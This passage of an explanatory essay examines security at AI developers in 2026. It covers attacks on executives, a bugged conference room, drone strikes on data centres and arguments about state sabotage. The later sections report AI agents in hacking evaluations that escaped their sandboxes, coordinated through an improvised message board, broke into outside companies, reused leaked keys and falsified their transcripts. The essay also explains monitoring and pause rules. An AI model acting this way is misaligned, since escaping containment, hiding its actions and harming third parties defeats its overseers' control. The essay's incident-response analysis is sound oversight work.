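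One remedy is to give someone with legal authority access to everything. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. The company would then no longer choose who reads it, and elected officials could act on what they learned. But more people would have a guide to faster AI research, and Congress is an obvious target for spies. The Senate's inquiry into DES also shows that a committee with full access can still fail to convince the public.

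Redactions could also expire. The fission papers appeared after six years and IBM's explanation of DES after about twenty, because the secrets were valuable for that long. AI methods lose their value much faster. If Anthropic published the missing evidence at the end of 2027, rivals would probably gain little from it, and outsiders could check whether METR had been right. The evidence would come too late to act on, but the company would have to make its redactions knowing that people would eventually read the redacted text.

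## Protecting people, offices and data centres

A developer can keep a method or a finding secret, but it is harder to hide where its executives live, and its data centres are visible from the air. In the spring of 2026, attackers targeted both executives and data centres.

### Threats and attacks on staff

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, about three miles away, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and supposed addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack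 On AI Company* (2026).

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of both acts. California has charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a guard at the house (Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). He also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty in May, and his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis rather than any wish to do harm (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August (Rodríguez, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The attacker may not have acted alone. In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

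Five days after the fire, a man got into Anthropic's lobby by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed". He had apparently come to warn the company, and he left without violence or an arrest. The Wall Street Journal, which saw the police records, also found two threats with more personal motives. A man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children because he believed the company had stolen his work. In June, a man in Oklahoma wrote that he would bring a pistol to the office because he couldn't reach a human about a refund.

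The best-known figure for the wider trend comes from Liferaft, a company that scans social media and the dark web for large firms. It counted seven times as many digital threats against AI chiefs and data centres in May as in late February. The published figure is only a ratio, so the rise could be from ten to seventy or from a thousand to seven thousand. The company also has a commercial interest in alarming its customers. The comparison starts around the outbreak of the Iran war on 28 February, which would probably have led to more threats against data centres even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed. Threats fell somewhat in June. I think the figure is decent evidence that hostility rose quickly in the spring, but no evidence of how many people are prepared to act.

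### Guards, watch lists and plain clothes

Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. One of its security employees wrote online that his job in 2025 was to protect Dario Amodei, and soon grew to cover the founders, other top executives and their families around the world. Mother Jones (2026) found that OpenAI was advertising four corporate security jobs the day after the fire, including one for an analyst with counterintelligence experience and one for a security leader at its data centres.

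**Entry control** failed at Anthropic in an ordinary way: a badge reader checks only the badge, so two people can enter on one. The usual remedy is a turnstile or a pair of doors that admits one person at a time, which costs little but makes employees queue. It also helps if staff challenge strangers, though most people find this embarrassing. Anthropic tells its guards to calm intruders down and not to detain them. That makes a fight in the lobby less likely, but it lets an intruder walk away and come back.

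Anthropic keeps track of people it considers a concern. Its guards and analysts record what each person writes or does over months, and look for signs of escalation, such as a move from insults to questions about an executive's address. A spokesman told the Journal that the company was already monitoring several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police.

Such monitoring produces far more suspects than attackers. Suppose 20,000 people post hostile messages about a company in a year, and four of them will attempt something violent. If analysts correctly pick out three of the four, and wrongly pick out 1% of the rest, they will have 203 people to watch, of whom three are dangerous. A security team can monitor 203 people, but it can't ask the police to arrest them. Some attackers also give analysts very little evidence. Moreno-Gama had posted about 34 messages on the online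 forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against building more powerful AI. The group says that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that it had flagged one as "ambiguous".

AI companies increasingly discourage ordinary employees from wearing clothes with the company logo, particularly in unfamiliar areas. Executives get drivers, guards at home and sometimes armed escorts. A Silicon Valley security firm told the Journal that technology executives tend to ask for guards who don't look like bodyguards.

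Most published spending figures come from companies that do not train frontier models. In 2025 Oracle, which rents out data centres, spent $5.6 million on protecting executives, up 85.5% in a year, mostly on the home of its chairman, Larry Ellison. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, spent nearly $3 million, up 150%. Salesforce, another software company, spent about $4 million, up $1 million. Among technology companies in the S&P 500 index, 38.1% disclosed such spending, compared with 26.8% in 2021. These figures cover 2025, so they don't include any spending in response to the later fire at Altman's house.

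Meta trains frontier models and has reported spending more than $20 million a year on security for Mark Zuckerberg and his family since 2018, when its critics were worried about social media and elections. Rich and unpopular executives hired guards long before most people took AGI seriously. The measures are also cheap for what they protect. Oracle's whole budget for them equals a little over an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate, so a developer could justify the expense without any belief about AGI.

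### A device behind the television

Physical security also protects conversations. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. It accuses him of hiding a listening device on 28 September behind the television in a conference room where executives, and sometimes officials, discussed sensitive matters. Investigators say they later found similar components at his home, and photographs on his phone of televisions in other OpenAI rooms, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarises reporting by Fortune. He had also allegedly used an internal tool to search for information on the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state AI company.

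Prosecutors say Alfozan often wrote to a representative of the Saudi royal family, who allegedly offered him a part in an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate offered to guarantee $1 million in bail, but the judge kept him in custody. Alfozan has lived in the United States for 15 years and had not entered a plea. He faces a single charge of intercepting conversations, or trying to, which doesn't require prosecutors to prove that he worked for a foreign government.

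OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the weights, but much less so about the company's methods and plans, which people discuss in conference rooms. Turnstiles don't stop a colleague with a valid badge. Technicians can sweep a room for radio signals, but a recorder that stores sound until its owner collects it emits almost none, so someone has to search the room by hand, including behind the furniture. Secure government buildings avoid much of this work by banning personal electronics from sensitive rooms.

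### What an attacker could do at a data centre

A thief inside a data centre could take drives holding copies of the weights, attach a probe to a machine that is using them, or add a device to the network and leave. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but it gives less protection against someone who has hours alone with running machines. A spy nearby might also learn something from the stray electrical signals computers give off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require enough protection against this. It also warned that monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster.

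A saboteur can shut down a data centre without getting near the chips by cutting its power or cooling, and much of the equipment for both stands outdoors. In April 2013 gunmen fired at a substation in Metcalf, near San Jose in California, from outside its fence and damaged 17 transformers. Repairs took almost a month, and the police never caught the gunmen. Large transformers can take years to replace, so a developer that guards its server halls but buys no spare transformers could still lose the use of a data centre for years.

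Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix, but flaws in the building itself are not. Adding the shielding or unbroken walls that the draft SL5 standard requires after construction would mean stripping a working hall. If a site costs $50 billion and has a useful life of five years, each month of closure wastes about $800 million. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its engineering rules that protection costs less when designers include it early, but also warns that the official view of the threat may change before a project is finished.

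It can change a great deal. The standard's building rules are meant to stop spies and thieves. In March 2026 the attackers used drones.

### Data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The blasts damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment.

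Amazon had planned for smaller failures. It divides each region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that two can keep running if one fails. In the UAE, the drones disabled two of the three. Amazon keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometres of each other so that the connections between them are fast (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). That distance protects against a flood or a local power cut, but not a volley of drones. The sites' guards, fences, cameras and alarms did not help against the drones either.

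Recovery has been slow. More than six months later, Amazon had restored just five computing services each in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. CRN's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reported that Amazon said in September it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already used backups to move elsewhere.

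Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it struck Amazon for supporting the American military. The strikes hit general cloud facilities, which are smaller than the sites that train frontier models, and nobody has reported that they interrupted a developer's model training.

On 3 April, however, the Guard directly threatened an AI site in a video that singled out Stargate UAE, a huge computing complex under construction in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its intended first tenant. A spokesman promised "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology sites with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, renewed the threat against American data centres in the region and predicted an economic crisis worse than that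 of 1929. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, points out that Rezaei offered no evidence Iran could do so much damage, and that Gulf states have intercepted many of its missiles and drones.

The threats seem to have had some effect anyway. The UAE had planned a single campus of 26 square kilometres but will now probably spread most of it around the country, according to four people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and interceptors for drones and missiles. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned. The Journal reported in September that OpenAI still had not signed a lease.

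Spreading a campus across several sites makes it harder to destroy but easier to steal from, because every site needs its own guards, vetted technicians and secure connections. The draft SL5 standard instead keeps each group of machines that holds the weights within a single site. A developer worried about both missiles and spies may have to prioritise one threat, or train in a country where missile attacks are unlikely.

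### States or individuals?

When Ilya Sutskever talked about a bunker, he expected governments to come for the people who had built AGI. No such case is publicly known so far. The people known to have threatened developers' staff seem to have acted on their own behalf. OpenAI had prepared for foreign agents, but the most serious attack was a firebomb thrown at its chief executive's gate. The person accused of throwing it wrote of humanity's "impending extinction", a fear OpenAI shared in its 2023 plan, which said the company would treat the risks of AGI as existential.

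It would be unfair to conclude that warnings about AI cause violence. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time, and PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which both campaign on the dangers of AI, condemned violence. Altman suggested in a blog post that a critical magazine article about him had played a part, but Mother Jones found no support for this. The Journal reports that some leaders who once gave dire warnings about jobs now prefer to talk about AI's benefits. If they are doing so for their own safety, the public is losing information because of a few violent people.

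The irony is also weaker than it looks, because Iran, a state, did more damage in one morning than all the individual attackers combined. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan's contacts, a second government may have had some link to the device at OpenAI. Neither case shows a state trying to seize or stop AGI, since Iran gave a military reason and nobody has shown what the Saudi contacts wanted. But intelligence services try not to leave evidence, so their activity would be harder to detect than a man attacking a glass door with a chair. The order of events isn't surprising either, since anyone can fill a bottle with petrol, and governments have little reason to risk a crisis over AGI before they think it is close.

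### The argument that states will sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this restraint will not last. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's project could threaten a state either by succeeding, which would give the rival overwhelming power, or by escaping its makers' control, which would harm everybody. A state that expects either outcome has a strong reason to interfere. It also has the means, because data centres are large, fixed in place and need a lot of electricity.

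*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War threat of mutual nuclear destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage a training run, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres and power stations, and finally bomb them. If every state expects its rivals to respond this way, the threat should deter them all from racing ahead to superintelligence. The paper recommends making the steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war, and building data centres far from cities.

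The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the threatened response comes afterwards. With AI, a state has to act before the dangerous system exists, based on whatever it can learn about a rival's research. Even METR, which Anthropic invited in, could share only part of the evidence on how fast the company was moving with its readers. A foreign government that knows less might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

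Destroying a building might also achieve little. Developers keep copies of their weights in several places, and the staff who know the methods would survive an attack on the machines. The attack would delay the developer by only months, and bombing a data centre in the United States or China might start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly answer this by arguing that quiet sabotage is much less risky and need only make a race too slow and expensive to be worthwhile. That is plausible while developers' defences are weak. If they reach SL5, the quiet options mostly disappear, and a frightened government would be left with the violent ones. I don't think this is a reason to leave developers vulnerable to theft, but better security could make a crisis more dangerous unless governments also have some way to reassure each other.

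The Iran war shows that cheap drones can disable large data centres for months, and that even a threat can disrupt a project worth tens of billions of dollars. It is weaker evidence of whether a country would strike first, or attack data centres on American soil, because Iran was already under attack and was retaliating in the Gulf. The UAE responded by dispersing and hardening the site rather than giving it up. If other countries do the same, the threat of sabotage will deter less each year.

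### How nuclear plants decide what to defend against

The owner of a nuclear power station faces a similar range of attackers, from trespassers to armies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rather than the owner, decides which attacks every plant must withstand. Its "design basis threat" includes a team with military training, automatic weapons and explosives, whose members are willing to kill and die and have help from an employee. It also includes truck bombs, bombs on boats and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers secret.

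The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests each nuclear plant with a mock assault at least once every three years. A trained team with laser weapons tries to reach enough equipment that a real attack would cause a meltdown, while the plant's guards try to stop it. Although plants know roughly when to expect the team, tests in the 1990s exposed serious weaknesses at about half of them, most of which presumably looked well defended on paper.

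The rules also exempt the owner of a nuclear plant from having to protect it against an attack by "an enemy of the United States". The government adopted that exemption in 1967, after an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida asked whether it could survive an attack from Cuba. The company pays for guards against lesser threats, and the armed forces are responsible for the rest.

AI developers have nothing equivalent. RAND's security levels describe attackers in a similar way, but no regulator assigns a level to developers, and a company can revise its own list of the attackers it plans for, as Anthropic did when it excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025. Regulators can also weaken their requirements under industry pressure. In 2006 Congress's auditors found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft description of the threat after the industry objected, which gave the impression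 that they had done so because of cost. But the auditors could compare the two drafts and criticise the change, whereas an outsider who suspects a developer of the same thing usually has only the final version.

A design basis threat for AI might require the developer to stop armed intruders, a truck bomb and a corrupt technician, and leave drones and missiles to the government. That seems to me more useful than arguing over whether companies should be "state-proof", because both sides would know what to buy. Testing would be harder than at a nuclear reactor, where it is easy to see whether mock attackers have reached the pumps. A thief at an AI developer needs only to copy a file, so inspectors would have to combine a mock raid on the building with a simulated hack, then check whether anybody had noticed.

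### What a shelter could protect

The American government built its Cold War shelters for people whose authority had to survive. Military commanders had Raven Rock, inside a mountain in Pennsylvania, and civilian officials had Mount Weather in Virginia. For Congress, the government built a bunker under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, with bunks for about 1,100 people. Workers finished it around 1962, and caretakers posing as the hotel's television repairmen kept it ready for thirty years.

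The Greenbrier bunker was out of date almost as soon as it was ready. Its location, some 250 miles from Washington, made sense when bombers would have given hours of warning, but missiles cut that to half an hour or less. The bunker could not have survived a direct hit, so it depended on secrecy, and the government gave it up after The Washington Post revealed it in 1992. Planners also misjudged the people they meant to save. The Chief Justice, Earl Warren, reportedly handed back his pass to a government shelter when he learned that his wife couldn't come.

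A shelter for AI researchers would have all these problems, and the researchers would also need a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, which no private shelter is likely to contain. A president, by contrast, can govern from a bunker with a telephone and a few advisers. If the researchers stayed connected to machines outside, an attacker could stop their work by cutting the cable or the power, without attacking the shelter, and if they disconnected, they would be safe but could do very little.

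A shelter could still save lives. Thick walls would keep out a mob for a few days, and might hold up kidnappers until the police arrived. A deep enough shelter would help in an air raid. It would be nearly useless against the researchers' own government, which could turn off the water, send officers with a warrant, or just wait. It also wouldn't help if AGI went wrong, as Altman conceded of his own basements. And a shelter only works for people who have time to reach it, which they would not have had when someone threw a bottle over Altman's fence early one Friday morning.

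## Responding when a model breaks out of a test

Guards and locks keep outsiders away from a developer's models, but in the spring and summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got out of their tests and broke into the systems of unrelated companies.

All four cases began with cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. The tester hides a piece of text, called a flag, inside a program or a made-up company's network, and the model passes if it breaks in and retrieves the flag. Testers switch off many of the safeguards that customers get, to see what the model can do without them. The sandbox is then almost the only barrier between the model and the outside world.

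### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI realised that its own models had broken in. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

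OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident during ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task, took the test, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Agents stuck on unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat, began leaving each other messages in an internal service they all used, and got onto the internet through flaws in that service. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

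Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of OpenAI's missed warnings comes from the company itself.

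In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed a shared service. The security team found signs of an intruder with administrator powers, rebuilt the service, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found a new way onto the internet.

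Fifty-five days passed between the first forbidden internet access, on 26 May, and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. The people who responded in June had most of the facts, but they had no rule for treating agents passing notes out of their sandboxes as an emergency. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the message board meant.

### What the other developers found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day after seeing the first suspicious transcripts, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation from a test environment run by Irregular, a security-testing firm. Anthropic had told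 the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. In the most serious one, a model took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

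Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Someone reading transcripts at random would need to read about 15,000 to have an even chance of finding one of the six, so developers need software to scan them all.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also reached the internet and hacked another organisation. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1, that it had changed the victim's internal systems, and that the test was again with Irregular.

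In tests that Irregular ran in May, Gemini entered the systems of three companies that shared names with fictional targets. Google made sure that the companies knew, but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported the case on 18 September. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google chose not to tell the public because it thought its safety measures had worked, as the model stopped each time it recognised that a company was real. That is a weak reason for silence, since the model stopped only after it had got in, and other testers could have learned from the case.

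Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes a technical paper by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, which found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at its own tests. The agents' attempts to attack outsiders failed, and the institute knew of no harm. But the tests ran from 25 to 28 July, after OpenAI had publicly disclosed what its agents had done.

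| Tester | Who noticed | How long it went unseen | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face saw the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own models | 55 days from the first forbidden internet access, nine from the start of the attack on Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, by searching old runs | About three months for the earliest incident | 30 July |
| Meta | Unclear, though Irregular warned its clients in late July | Unclear | 5 August |
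| Google | Probably Irregular | Probably about two months | 18 September, from the press |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Nine days at most | By 5 August |

### The sprint and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI first shut down all known work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. It had done this by 23 July, but found one more copy on 29 July. It also paused some training for two weeks. Brockman described a security sprint that halted a quarter of production engineering projects. The sprint could quickly clear a backlog of known weaknesses, but engineers eventually return to their products while models keep getting better at finding new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences.

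The more lasting change came on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new rules are separate from the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still rewriting when it announced them, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. That process suits a decision about releasing a model, which can take weeks, but it doesn't help an engineer who must decide immediately whether to stop a test.

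In the new monitoring system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

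eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the pause as automatic, which it isn't yet. People still decide. But the rule reverses the burden of proof. In June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run, and under the August rule they would have needed a reason to let it continue. The June alert was genuine, so they would have had to pause, provided that the system had rated it severe enough.

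OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the monitoring to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

Software can also do a lot in half an hour. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide whether to pause the agents. Agents working at that speed could take about 300 actions before a pause, which is far fewer than 17,600 but could still be enough to steal a password. OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

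OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model that might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. Fear of what Astra could do probably explains the strictest rules, which apply to that model, but OpenAI also wrote that it first restricted its research models immediately after the incident. Although the company had long warned about the dangers of AGI and already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, it had not written the rule that staff needed in June. It began adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to the plan only after its models had attacked another company.

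### What an incident plan has to settle

Researchers had proposed plans for such emergencies before 2026. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) covers cases where people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. It divides the problem into detecting the loss of control, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. In practice, a company has to decide six things before an incident.

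A response plan first needs a trigger. RAND's researchers want developers and governments to agree on what counts as loss of control, because people who disagree about that will waste the first hours of an incident arguing. The best triggers are events that a tired engineer can recognise, such as any internet traffic from a sandbox that should have none. "The model seems misaligned" is a poor trigger, because someone would have to diagnose the problem before anyone has investigated it. OpenAI is drafting a list of triggers graded by severity, which includes agents communicating across separate runs and getting past another company's security.

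Somebody must then have the power to stop the run without asking permission. This person needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and a promise that nobody will punish them for a false alarm. The head of the experiment is a bad choice because they want its results. OpenAI now lets the staff it pages end an experiment, but it lists "decision rights" among the things it still has to clarify. Somebody at Anthropic had the authority to stop every cybersecurity evaluation within a day, but the company's account doesn't identify the role.

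**Isolation** requires more than switching off the model. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to cancel every password the model could have seen, remove whatever it left on other machines, and find every copy of the weights. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes graded steps for models already in use, from limiting certain users or functions to withdrawing the model.

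Once a model is running on machines that its developer doesn't control, the options for responding get much worse. In another RAND paper from 2025, Michael Vermeer considered three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other software to hunt it. None looked reliable, and all could do enormous damage. Developers therefore have to contain a model while it is still inside one company.

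Responders also need to preserve evidence before they wipe and rebuild machines. OpenAI kept the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July, which later helped it reconstruct events. An AI agent under investigation may also have edited the record. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts so that they showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI says no such attempt affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. The two statements may concern different records, but investigators can't rely on a transcript alone, so developers need a second log on machines that the model can't reach.

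Developers should tell victims early, even before they are sure what happened, so that victims can cancel stolen passwords at once. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. Anthropic had already found evidence of the break-ins but waited from Friday to Monday, which seems slow. A developer that waits for a legal duty to notify the authorities may never do so. California's law, for example, treats loss of control as a reportable incident mainly when it causes death or injury.

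The last decision is when to restart. OpenAI's worst mistake was probably restarting on 7 July, when it had closed the security holes it knew about but hadn't worked out why agents were looking for holes. After 20 July it was stricter and considered each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. A sensible minimum before restarting would be that the company can explain the cause, a simulated attack on the repaired system has failed, and someone outside the project has agreed. The Decoder reported that METR also wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents.

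OpenAI has published more of its plan than the other developers, including the alert, the time limit and the stages of monitoring, but it has not yet said who approves a restart. Anthropic has published a dated account of what it did and promised continuous monitoring and tougher checks on suppliers, but the account gives no comparable rule for future incidents. Google's public statement covers little beyond telling the victims and changing the tests. Two days after Meta's disclosure, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask Mark Zuckerberg about containment, detection and who authorises tests with reduced safeguards, which suggests that the disclosure had not settled these questions. xAI's 2025 framework is unusually direct about the worst case. It names loss of control as a possible emergency and says that the company would notify law enforcement and, if necessary, temporarily shut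 the system down completely.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped.

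Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same thing began to happen at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote memos warning that operators elsewhere needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. OpenAI's June alert failed in much the same way, because the people who understood the alert either didn't think it was urgent or didn't reach anyone who did.

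The authorities were also unprepared. Two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people evacuated. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, then required every plant to have an approved emergency plan. Authorities must plan to shelter or evacuate people within about ten miles of a plant, and to protect food and water within about fifty. Plants classify emergencies on a four-step scale, based largely on instrument readings and other observable events, and must alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring one. Each plant holds a full exercise with those authorities every two years.

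The electricity companies also founded their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), before the end of 1979. It collects reports of failures from every American nuclear plant, works out the lessons and sends them to the rest. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, also grade each plant confidentially, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. After the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO's president told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and top executives soon left.

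INPO had power because each company knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, and because a regulator backed it. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per plant in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, though better equipment and stricter regulation also helped. INPO was still fallible. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, which years of inspections had missed.

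AI has nothing like the emergency zones, and distance would be the wrong measure for harm that travels over the internet. A closer equivalent would be a list of the outside services that a model could reach first if it broke out of a test, with a 24-hour phone number for each. Developers run simulated attacks on their own security, but none has publicly reported a full drill in which staff practise stopping a model, warning its victims and briefing the government. Such a drill would take few resources compared with a quarter of a company's engineering projects.

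The nearest thing to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share information about threats, but it has no inspectors and gives no grades. Two public catalogues have entries on the summer's break-ins: the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1649* and the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). Such catalogues are useful for counting incidents, but they can't include undisclosed failures, and the organizations that run them can't inspect the company where a failure happened.

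Still, for a few days in July the industry did roughly what INPO does. OpenAI published its failure, Anthropic searched for similar ones and told Irregular, and Irregular warned the other developers. This probably uncovered break-ins that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but it depended on OpenAI disclosing its failure voluntarily, and a company can choose to stay silent, as Google did. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has since supported common standards for reporting serious incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants to work with China on a system for disclosing such incidents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

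### Badly built tests or misaligned models?

The developers disagree about whether their incidents were alignment failures. Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). According to Bangla Mirror's *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026), Google denied that its case was misalignment, on the grounds that the model had stopped. OpenAI accepted that its models' actions were misaligned with their tasks.

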